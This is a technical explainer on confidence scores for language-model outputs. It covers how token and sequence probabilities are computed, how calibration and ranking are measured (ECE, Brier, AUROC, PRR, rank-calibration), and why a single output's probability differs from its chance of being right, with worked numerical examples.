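# Confidence scores in text generation: whether they are calibrated, and what the shape of the output distribution adds

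## How a text generator assigns probabilities, and what a confidence score is

Text-generation models translate documents, write summaries and answer questions, and some of their output is wrong. A model computes a probability for everything it produces. A confidence score is a number, often that probability or something derived from it, meant to show how likely an output is to be right, or how good it is. An organisation could use a reliable score to accept high-scored outputs and have a person check the rest. Whether the score is reliable enough for this depends a good deal on what the probabilities measure.

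### Tokens, softmax and temperature

A model writes in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model produces one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, whose size Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at the order of 10,000 to 100,000. At each step the network takes in the prompt and whatever it has already written, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be of any size, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for a token v with logit z_v,

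p(v) = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u).

The result is the next-token distribution. Every token has a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Temperature is a setting that divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
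|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Low temperatures concentrate probability on the leading token and high ones spread it out, but the order of the tokens stays the same. With the same network and prompt, the leading token's probability ranges from about 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the temperature, which is one reason not to read it as the chance of being right. Users of commercial models can often set the temperature themselves. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives its range as 0 to 2.

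### The probability of a whole output

The chain rule of probability extends this from tokens to texts. The sequence probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt asks when a museum opens and the output is "From ten.", which is three tokens if the full stop counts as one. If the model gives "From" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "ten" 0.9 after "From", and the full stop 0.9 after "From ten", the sequence probability is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. (Real models also produce an end marker, whose probability would be included in the product.) Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which here gives −0.916 − 0.105 − 0.105, or about −1.13. Developers therefore call these numbers "logprobs".

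No factor in the product can exceed 1, so longer outputs tend to have lower probabilities. The usual remedy is the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "From ten." it is the cube root of 0.324, about 0.69. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with experiments, notes that without normalisation, long outputs would look more uncertain just because of their length.

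An output's probability also depends on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and computed the length-normalised probability of each answer after three different texts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which also asked for a stated probability, even though the answers and their accuracy were the same in both cases.

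### What greedy decoding, sampling and beam search return

The decoding method is the rule for choosing tokens from the distribution to produce a text. It matters here because several of the scores discussed below need more than one candidate output.

In the museum example, suppose the model gives "At" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "From" a probability of 0.4. After "At", "nine" has a probability of 0.4 and "ten" has 0.35. After "From", "ten" has 0.9. The full stop then has a probability of 0.9 in every case.

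Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and returns a single output. In this example, the output is "At nine.", with a sequence probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Greedy decoding misses "From ten.", which is nearly twice as probable, because that answer starts with the less probable token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the method's standard weaknesses.

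Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can return different outputs. If the distribution is unaltered, whole outputs appear in proportion to their sequence probabilities. A hundred runs should return about 32 copies of "From ten.", 18 of "At nine." and 16 of "At ten.", with other answers making up the rest. Counting samples is therefore a way to estimate probabilities that one cannot see.

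Deployed systems usually alter the distribution, though. Aboulalaâ estimates that implausible tokens together typically have a few per cent of the probability at each step. At 3%, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a context that includes the mistake. Developers respond by removing the least probable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. The outputs then no longer appear at the rates that the original probabilities imply.

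Beam search keeps the N most probable partial outputs at each step, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the best N. With N = 2, it starts from "At" and "From". At the second step it keeps "From ten" (0.36) and "At nine" (0.20) and drops "At ten" (0.175). It finishes with two candidates, "From ten." at 0.324 and "At nine." at 0.18. The result is a ranked list of distinct outputs with their probabilities, and it is the same on every run. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that greedy decoding is repeatable too. Beam search may not find the most probable output, because it can discard a weak beginning that had a strong continuation. The candidates differ as strings of tokens but not necessarily in meaning, so a wider beam would have counted "From ten." and "At ten." as two candidates.

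The difference between samples and beams is large for short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, for each of 2,000 trivia questions. Among the shorter answers, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Ten beams would have given ten different answers. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) used up to 100 beams per input, which takes a lot of computation.

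Conversational systems, where most people encounter language models, had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ. The method suits translation and other tasks where the input largely determines the output, but in open-ended writing the most probable text tends to be short, bland or repetitive. A chatbot that answers by sampling does not produce a list of beams, so a score based on beams requires a separate search.

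### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next in a very large corpus. The resulting probabilities estimate how often a given continuation follows a given passage in writing of that kind. No term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct, as Aboulalaâ stresses. A falsehood that many people have written can have a higher probability than the truth.

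A post-trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is the same network after further training on instructions, on people's preferences between outputs, or on rewards for good results. This training favours outputs that a person or an automatic grader would approve of, so the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of how often something occurs in text. It is not obvious in advance whether this moves them closer to the chance that the output is right or further from it. A result found on one kind of model may not hold for the other.

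### What a confidence score is for

Someone who runs a text generator at scale cannot check everything it writes, but can use a confidence score to decide what to check first. A hospital that translates its discharge notes by machine might send every translation that scores below some threshold to a human translator and release the others unread. A question-answering service might return no answer when the score is below the threshold. Flores and colleagues name both uses, review and abstention. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third, in which software takes the score as a signal to fall back on some other procedure, without involving a person. In each case, choosing the threshold means weighing the money spent on checking against the harm done by errors that no one catches.

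A confidence score is the number a formula returns, and it does not require the machine to have a feeling or make a judgement. Researchers differ on what the score should do. Flores and colleagues want it to rise and fall with the quality of the output, as measured by a translation metric or a human grader. Kim and Kang define it as expressing how likely an answer is to be correct, which is more demanding. A score that runs from 3 to 40 could rise with quality but would make no sense as a probability.

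### Four sources of scores

The scores that take the least computation use the probabilities from a single run of the model. They include the sequence probability, its length-normalised version, and the average entropy of the next-token distributions, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. All of them require access to the model's probabilities. The sequence probability needs only the values for the tokens in the output, while the average entropy strictly needs the whole distribution at every step.

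Other scores use the distribution over several candidates. A single output can have low probability either because the model found no good output or because it divided the probability among many good ones, as happens when a sentence has a dozen acceptable translations. Flores and colleagues argue that a score should distinguish these cases by how the probabilities fall off from the best candidate to the rest. This requires several candidates, from beam search or sampling, and the sequence probability of each.

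Agreement among samples gives a confidence score without using the model's probabilities. The model is run several times on the same prompt, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an answer that appears in six samples out of ten, for a score of 0.6. A variant measures how similar the samples are to the answer the user will see. This approach requires extra runs and a way to decide when two differently worded answers agree, since exact string matching would miss many agreements.

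The remaining way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model writes this stated confidence in its reply, usually as a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage, so the method needs only the reply's text. The request can accompany the question or come afterwards in a new prompt that contains the question and the answer, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). Hedging words such as "probably" can replace the number, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups them with numeric stated confidence.

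P(True) is the probability a model puts on the token "True" when it is given a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Fadeeva and colleagues trace it to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. The score comes from the next-token distribution rather than from anything the model writes, so computing it requires access to the probabilities. Without that access, one could only ask the question repeatedly and count the replies.

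Token probabilities have become hard to obtain in practice. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that the model returns log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and that requesting them at any other reasoning setting produces an error. According to a guide from OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, users of GPT-6.2 Astra cannot obtain token probabilities, though they can still compare repeated answers or ask the model to state its confidence. Research on probability-based scores relies mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which are often much smaller than the models the public uses.

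How useful confidence scores are depends on whether they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right. It also depends on whether the shape of the distribution over candidate outputs improves on the probability of a single output by enough to justify the computation needed to produce the candidates.

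## Two tests of a confidence score, calibration and ranking

A confidence score is poorly calibrated if, for example, outputs scored 0.9 are right only half the time. It ranks poorly if bad outputs score higher than good ones. A hospital that wants to release every translation with at least a 95% chance of being right needs calibrated scores. To choose the fifty translations its one translator has time to check each day, it only needs a score that ranks the worst fifty lowest.

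### What perfect calibration requires

Write C for the confidence score of an output, and let A be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated if

P(A = 1 | C = c) = c, for every value c that the score takes.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) studies image and document classifiers, and it set off much of the current interest in calibration. It defines perfect calibration as follows.

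Calibration applies to groups of outputs. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single output is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 or 0.7. Averaging over a group can also hide errors within it. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, gives every answer a score of 0.8, and is right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, although it is too low for history and too high for chemistry. If users start asking more about chemistry than history, the score is no longer calibrated. Calibration therefore depends on the model and the population of inputs as well as the score.

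### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the effect of bins

Most scores vary continuously, so two outputs rarely have the same score, and nobody can check calibration separately at each value. The usual solution is to sort the outputs into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its outputs that are right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the mean score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Meteorologists were compiling tables of this kind for rain forecasts by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). Guo and colleagues warn that the plain diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few outputs.

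The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number of outputs, acc_b is the share of the bin's outputs that are right, and conf_b is their mean score. Suppose one bin has 60 outputs with a mean score of 0.95, and 80% of them are right. The only other bin has 40 outputs with a mean score of 0.65, and 65% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in this example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average.

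ECE is by far the most common measure of calibration (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *How Flawed Is ECE?*), but its value depends on the choice of bins. Errors can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose outputs scored 0.62 are right 90% of the time and equally many outputs scored 0.68 are right 40% of the time. Every score is off by 0.28, but a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has a mean score and an accuracy of 0.65, so its measured error is zero. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and constructed cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

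Narrow bins can exaggerate miscalibration when data are limited, because the accuracy in a small bin varies by chance. In the extreme case of one output per bin, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 has a gap of 0.2 when the output is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The expected gap is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the same reason, as Lane notes, a model's measured ECE falls as the test set grows, which makes it hard to compare results from datasets of different sizes. Bins with equal numbers of outputs reduce the bias, though some of them may be very wide. Equal-width bins are still in use, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten.

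Another weakness Lane lists is that a small absolute gap can be a large relative error, which matters for sequence probabilities because they are often tiny. If outputs scored 0.001 are right 1% of the time, the score is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.009.

ECE can also jump when scores barely change. If ten outputs all have a score of 0.5 and five of them are right, the ECE is 0. Suppose the scores of the right outputs then rise to 0.501 and those of the wrong ones fall to 0.499. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall on either side of a boundary and the ECE becomes 0.499, but with fifteen they share the middle bin and the ECE is still 0.

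Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to avoid this. In place of bins it uses a sliding weighted average. At each point t between 0 and 1, the method averages the differences A − C over all outputs, giving the most weight to outputs whose scores are near t. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, adjusted at the ends of the range. Adding up the absolute values over all t gives

smECE(σ) = ∫ |E[K_σ(t, C) × (A − C)]| dt,

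where K_σ is the bell curve and E denotes the average over outputs. Because more smoothing never increases this error, there is exactly one width at which smECE(σ) equals σ, and that value is the SmoothECE. The user has nothing to choose. For the scores of 0.501 and 0.499 it comes to about 0.02.

Let d be the smallest average shift in the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d, so it is small exactly when the scores are close to calibrated. They concede that bins are reasonable when a score takes only a few values, as with Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10%. The same would apply to a model that states its confidence in round numbers.

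### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over outputs i of (C_i − A_i)².

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. To see what it measures, suppose outputs with score c are right with frequency q. Their average contribution is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (c − q)² is the squared calibration gap, and it disappears only when c equals q. Nobody can improve the expected Brier score by reporting anything other than the true frequency, a property that makes it a "strictly proper" score. The term q(1 − q) is small when the score separates the outputs into groups that are almost all right and groups that are almost all wrong. The Brier score thus mixes calibration with the ability to tell outputs apart, often called sharpness or resolution. (The original definition adds up the squared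 errors for "right" and "wrong" separately, which doubles the value, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show why it helps to report both numbers. They recorded P(True) from open-weight models for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Exactly one option in four is right, so a constant score of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE of any model and method in that comparison, 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 was no better than that of the constant, which can't distinguish right options from wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same ECE, 0.027, with a Brier score of 0.099.

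### AUROC, Spearman correlation and PRR

Ranking measures use only the order of the scores. The most common is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right output scores above every wrong one, random scores would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right outputs above each possible threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, and the area under it equals the chance described above.

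AUROC requires each output to be either right or wrong. Spearman correlation also works when quality is a matter of degree. It ranks the outputs once by score and once by quality, and measures how far the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d_i²) / (N(N² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of output i. Flores and colleagues use it to compare confidence scores with measures of text quality.

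The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, imitates the practical use of a score. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for such scores, credits it to a 2017 paper by Malinin and colleagues. Remove the outputs one by one, starting with the lowest score, and plot the average quality of those that remain. A good score gives a curve that rises quickly. The best possible curve is that of an "oracle" which knows the true quality and removes the worst output first, while random removal leaves the average where it was. Then

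PRR = (area under the score's curve − area under the random curve) / (area under the oracle's curve − area under the random curve).

Suppose four translations have qualities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and a score ranks them correctly except that it swaps the two worst. Removing translations one at a time, lowest score first, raises the average quality of the rest from 0.6 to 0.633, 0.85 and then 0.9. Removing them in the oracle's order gives 0.733, 0.85 and 0.9. The gains over 0.6 add up to 0.583 for the score and 0.683 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.583/0.683, or about 0.85. The Spearman correlation is 0.8. If the score instead swaps the middle two, the Spearman correlation is still 0.8 but the PRR falls to 0.78, because PRR depends on how much each mistake lowers the average quality of the remaining translations.

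Subtracting the random curve matters because a model that is nearly always right has a high rejection curve with any confidence score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, criticize a related measure for this reason, since it reports only the area under the curve.

PRRs in practice are well below 1. Fadeeva and colleagues tested many scores on six small open-weight models and averaged each score's PRR over six question-answering datasets. The highest average was 0.65, for a score that measures agreement among beam-search candidates, on the base version of Gemma 3 4B. P(True) averaged −0.11 on the post-trained version of Qwen 3 8B, slightly worse than random removal. These PRRs come from curves that stop at a maximum rejection rate, so they are not directly comparable with PRRs computed over the whole range.

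### Ten outputs and two scores

Suppose a model produces ten outputs and five are right. Score A gives the right ones 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the wrong ones 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. Score B gives all ten 0.5.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.445 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.424 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| PRR | 1 | 0 |

Score A has a mean of 0.945 and half the outputs are right, so its ECE is 0.945 − 0.5 = 0.445. In all 25 pairs of a right and a wrong output, the right one has the higher score, so a reviewer who checked the five lowest-scored outputs would find all five errors. Score B is perfectly calibrated, but all 25 pairs are ties, so the reviewer would have to choose five outputs at random. Its PRR of 0 is the average over random ways of breaking the ties. B has the better Brier score, even though only A helps a reviewer choose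 which outputs to check.

The maximum calibration error of score A depends on which bin 0.90 falls in. If it is in the top bin, the largest gap is 0.445. If it is in the bin below, as under Guo and colleagues' convention, that bin's only output is wrong and the largest gap is 0.90. The ECE is 0.445 in both cases.

Neither test implies the other, but the two faults are not equally serious. A strictly increasing function changes the values of a score and leaves the order alone, so it can repair score A. One such function is

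g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2000 × (s − 0.945))),

which sends every score from 0.95 upwards to almost exactly 1 and every score from 0.94 downwards to almost exactly 0. The ECE drops below 0.0001 and the AUROC is still 1. Finding a function like this requires labelled examples, and a function fitted to ten outputs might fail on the eleventh. No function can repair score B, because it would have to send the single value 0.5 to a single new value. More generally, no strictly increasing rescaling can change an AUROC, a Spearman correlation or a PRR. A better ranking needs new information about the outputs, such as the probabilities of other candidates.

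Reporting calibration alone can therefore hide the more serious fault. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) raises this objection to SmoothECE's diagrams, which include no measure of sharpness. In the paper's experiments, that omission made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. The paper's own diagrams show calibration and sharpness together.

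### When quality is a matter of degree

All the calibration measures so far treat each output as either right or wrong. That works for a trivia answer, but a translation can be accurate but clumsy, and a summary can omit one point out of six. For such outputs, "right 80% of the time" has no direct meaning.

Researchers often count an output as right if its quality exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5. Huang and colleagues tested this on answers to trivia questions from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model, and measured quality by word overlap with a reference answer. The sequence probability had the lowest AUROC of the scores they tested when the cut-off was below 0.2, and the highest when it was above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between the cut-offs. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks, where fewer outputs have a quality close to 0 or 1, so changing the cut-off reclassifies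 more of them.

Another approach keeps the degrees and redefines calibration. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, ask that a confidence score reflect the expected quality of the output. If Q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the condition becomes

E[Q | C = c] = c,

which reduces to ordinary calibration when Q can only be 0 or 1. ECE carries over if one replaces the share of right outputs in each bin with their mean quality.

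The redefined score is harder to interpret. A score of 0.8 now predicts a mean of 0.8 on one metric, but the same translations might average 0.6 on another. A mean of 0.8 could also describe a hundred fairly good translations, or eighty perfect ones and twenty useless ones, and a hospital would treat those two batches very differently. Flores and colleagues write that calibration measures for continuous outcomes still need work.

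### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that avoids both the cut-off and the need for scores between 0 and 1: on average, a higher confidence score should go with higher quality. Let m(c) be the mean quality of outputs with score c. The score is rank-calibrated if, for every c,

P(m(C) ≥ m(c)) = P(C ≥ c).

Rank calibration requires that if a score of 12.4 is in the top 10% of scores, the mean quality of outputs with that score is in the top 10% of mean qualities. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between these two percentile ranks. For scores that measure uncertainty, where low values are good, a score in the bottom 10% must correspond to a mean quality in the top 10%.

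Since m is unknown, Huang and colleagues estimate it with bins that contain equal numbers of outputs. For each bin, they compute the share of the other bins that have at least as high a mean quality, and the share that have at least as high a mean score. The absolute difference between the two shares is the bin's error, and the average error over all outputs is the estimated RCE. Suppose there are five bins, and their mean qualities, from the highest scores to the lowest, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.3. The bin with quality 0.7 has one bin above it by score and two by quality, so its error is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The bin with quality 0.75 has two above it by score and one by quality, so its error is also 0.25. The other bins have no error, and the RCE is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Huang and colleagues also plot each bin's quality rank against its score rank. This plot, which they call an indication diagram,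 shows where in the range the two rankings disagree.

RCE applies to scores on any scale, including those for which ECE is undefined, such as entropies. Huang and colleagues also proved that, when outputs are simply right or wrong, a rank-calibrated score can be made perfectly calibrated by a strictly monotone function. A low RCE therefore indicates that the score's only fault is that its values are wrong. If a score varies continuously but is unrelated to quality, its RCE is 0.5, while its ECE may be large or small depending on its values. For any two numbers above 0 and up to 0.5, there is a score whose RCE is the first and whose ECE is the second.

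In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the best score depended on the task. They tested the post-trained version of Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions, with word overlap as the measure of quality. On Natural Questions, the sequence probability had an RCE of 0.211, and a score based on agreement among samples had 0.035. On SQuAD, the sequence probability did better, with 0.053 against 0.179 for agreement. RCE needs no cut-off, but it still depends on the correctness function, the rule or metric that rates the outputs. When they rated the answers to Natural Questions by a neural measure of similarity instead of word overlap, the RCE of the sequence probability fell from 0.211 to 0.097.

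RCE does not depend on the values of the scores, so a low RCE does not mean that outputs scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. It also does not measure how much quality varies with the score. If accuracy rises steadily from 50% for the lowest scores to 51% for the highest, the RCE is 0, but the score is almost useless for deciding which outputs to check.

The ten outputs above show that RCE is not a measure of ranking ability either. If they are taken as the whole population, score A has an RCE of 0.2 and score B an RCE of 0, which makes B look better even though A has the better AUROC. Score A is penalised because it distinguishes 0.99 from 0.95 although outputs with either score are always right, and the definition counts such distinctions as errors. Score B has no such errors because it makes no distinctions. The case is artificial, since real accuracies are seldom exactly 0 or 1, but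 it is a reason to report RCE alongside AUROC or PRR. Huang and colleagues also say that they have not thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate. When neighbouring bins have nearly the same quality, chance can put them in the wrong order and raise the RCE.

### What papers mean by "calibration"

Papers often use the word "calibration" when they measure only ranking. Flores and colleagues use it in their title, but their evidence is that their scores correlate better with quality metrics than earlier scores did. Calibration would mean that 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are good, which a correlation cannot establish. They acknowledge that their scores can be miscalibrated because models can be overconfident in wrong answers.

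One way to check whether a paper's metric depends on the scores' values or only on their order is to ask whether it would change if every score were squared. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 preserves their order but turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. ECE, SmoothECE and the Brier score would generally change. AUROC, Spearman correlation, PRR and RCE would stay the same, so none of them can show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

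## Why the probability of one output is not the chance that it is right

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", and the sequence probability of that output is 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. The argument is:

1. The model gives this output probability p.
2. The model's probabilities track truth.
3. So this output is right with probability p.

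The first premise is true of the sequence probability by definition. The second is doubtful, because training on text teaches a model what people write, which can differ from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A model that perfectly reproduced the frequencies of written English would have the same bias.

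Teaching a model to answer questions creates another mismatch. Suppose a prompt asks for the next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always answers "heads" is right 60% of the time, but its probability for "heads" is 1. A model whose probability for "heads" is 0.6 answers "tails" on 40% of runs, and is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The first model is more accurate, even though its probability overstates its chance of being right. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a category error to treat such a gap as a failure of calibration. They would rather have the model state its probabilities in its reply, though they concede that these are often poorly calibrated too.

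Their argument leaves open whether output probabilities are good for ranking, and the experiments below show that they often are.

### Writing an output and being right

Even if the second premise held for answers, the conclusion would not follow for outputs. An output's sequence probability is the chance that the model writes exactly that string of tokens when it samples from its unaltered distribution. Each run produces one output, so the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, but their chances of being right can have any total. If a question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are both certainly right, yet their sequence probabilities cannot both exceed 0.5. If a question asks for the date of a battle that never took place, every date is wrong, yet the probabilities of all possible outputs still add up to 1.

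For a given question, the chance that a sampled output is right is

P(right) = sum of p(y) over all right outputs y.

The probability of a single right output equals the total probability of all right outputs only if no other right output has any probability. There are usually many others, some differing only in wording and some giving different answers. The gap grows with length, because a longer output has more places where another token would have done as well.

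### Length

If every token has a probability of 0.95, an output of 5 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.77 and an output of 50 tokens has one of 0.08. Much of the remaining 5% at each token usually belongs to alternatives that would have been just as good, such as a synonym or a comma. The sequence probability would be the chance that the output is right if each token instead had an independent 5% chance of containing an error that ruined the whole text, and almost every long output would then be wrong. Suppose a translation of 50 tokens contains ten places where two choices are equally good. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 equivalent translations, and if they are equally probable, none can have a sequence probability above 0.001.

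The length-normalised probability is 0.95 for both outputs, which removes the penalty. But the result is no longer the probability of any event, so even the first premise of the argument is false for this score. In the museum example from the first section, the length-normalised probabilities of "From ten.", "At nine." and "At ten." are 0.69, 0.56 and 0.54. They add up to 1.79, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outputs cannot exceed 1 in total. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out that the normalised value is not the probability with which the model produces the response. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls the procedure a heuristic and credits Malinin and Gales with making it popular.

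Averaging also hides doubt about a single token. In a 50-token sentence that states a date, the token for the year might have a probability of 0.1 and the other 49 tokens 0.99 each. The length-normalised probability is then about 0.95, even though the model gave 90% of the probability to other tokens where the year appears. One alternative, TokenSAR, weights tokens unequally, using a model of semantic similarity to derive the weights.

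Normalisation does not make a score independent of length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how several scores changed with the length of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. On German-to-English translation, the sequence probability fell as outputs grew longer, while the length-normalised probability rose. Automatic measures of translation quality showed little or no trend, so both scores were biased by length. A reviewer who checked the lowest-scoring translations would check too many long ones if they used sequence probability, and too many short ones if they used the normalised version.

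Vashurin and colleagues propose correcting the score for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from the length, using outputs without labels. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one shows whether an output scores high or low for its length. They report that this improved on the usual normalised scores.

Whether to normalise for length depends on the task, however, because in some tasks length is informative. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to school maths problems were more often wrong, while longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks they fit a second line to labelled examples and restore the part of the trend that reflects quality. In *TokUR* (2025), normalising for length with a plain average lowered the AUROC of the sequence likelihood on three sets of maths problems. The number of tokens was a competitive score by itself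 when shorter solutions were treated as more confident.

### Different wordings of one answer

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "The capital is Paris" 0.25, "It's Paris" 0.1 and all other outputs a combined 0.05. The first three outputs give the same answer, so that answer has a total probability of at least 0.95. A second model gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4. Both models give the output "Paris" a probability of 0.6, but the first gives a different answer on at most 5% of runs and the second does so on 40%.

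Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). They were concerned with multiple-choice questions, where software compares the probabilities of the listed options and picks the highest. If "computer" is the right option, some of the probability may go to "PC", which is not on the list, and a wrong option can then come out ahead. The probability that an option a loses in this way is

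P(all wordings of a) − P(a).

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds up these losses over the options and shows when they cannot change which option ranks first. One of its examples has the options "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". If their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30, all unlisted strings together have 0.15. Even if all of them meant "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still lead. In general, the leading option stays ahead whenever the total probability of the unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options.

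This condition makes the choice reliable, but not the confidence score. The total probability of all wordings of "whirlpool bath" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.70, and the probabilities of the two options don't narrow that range. A prompt that asks for the name alone would reduce the problem by making full sentences less probable. It would help little with summaries or translations, where the wording is part of the task.

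The obvious remedy is to group outputs that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities. Wagner and Abend point out that the groups are not always clear. "Probably heads" is close to "heads" but is a different claim, and a long output may contain several claims.

### Several right answers

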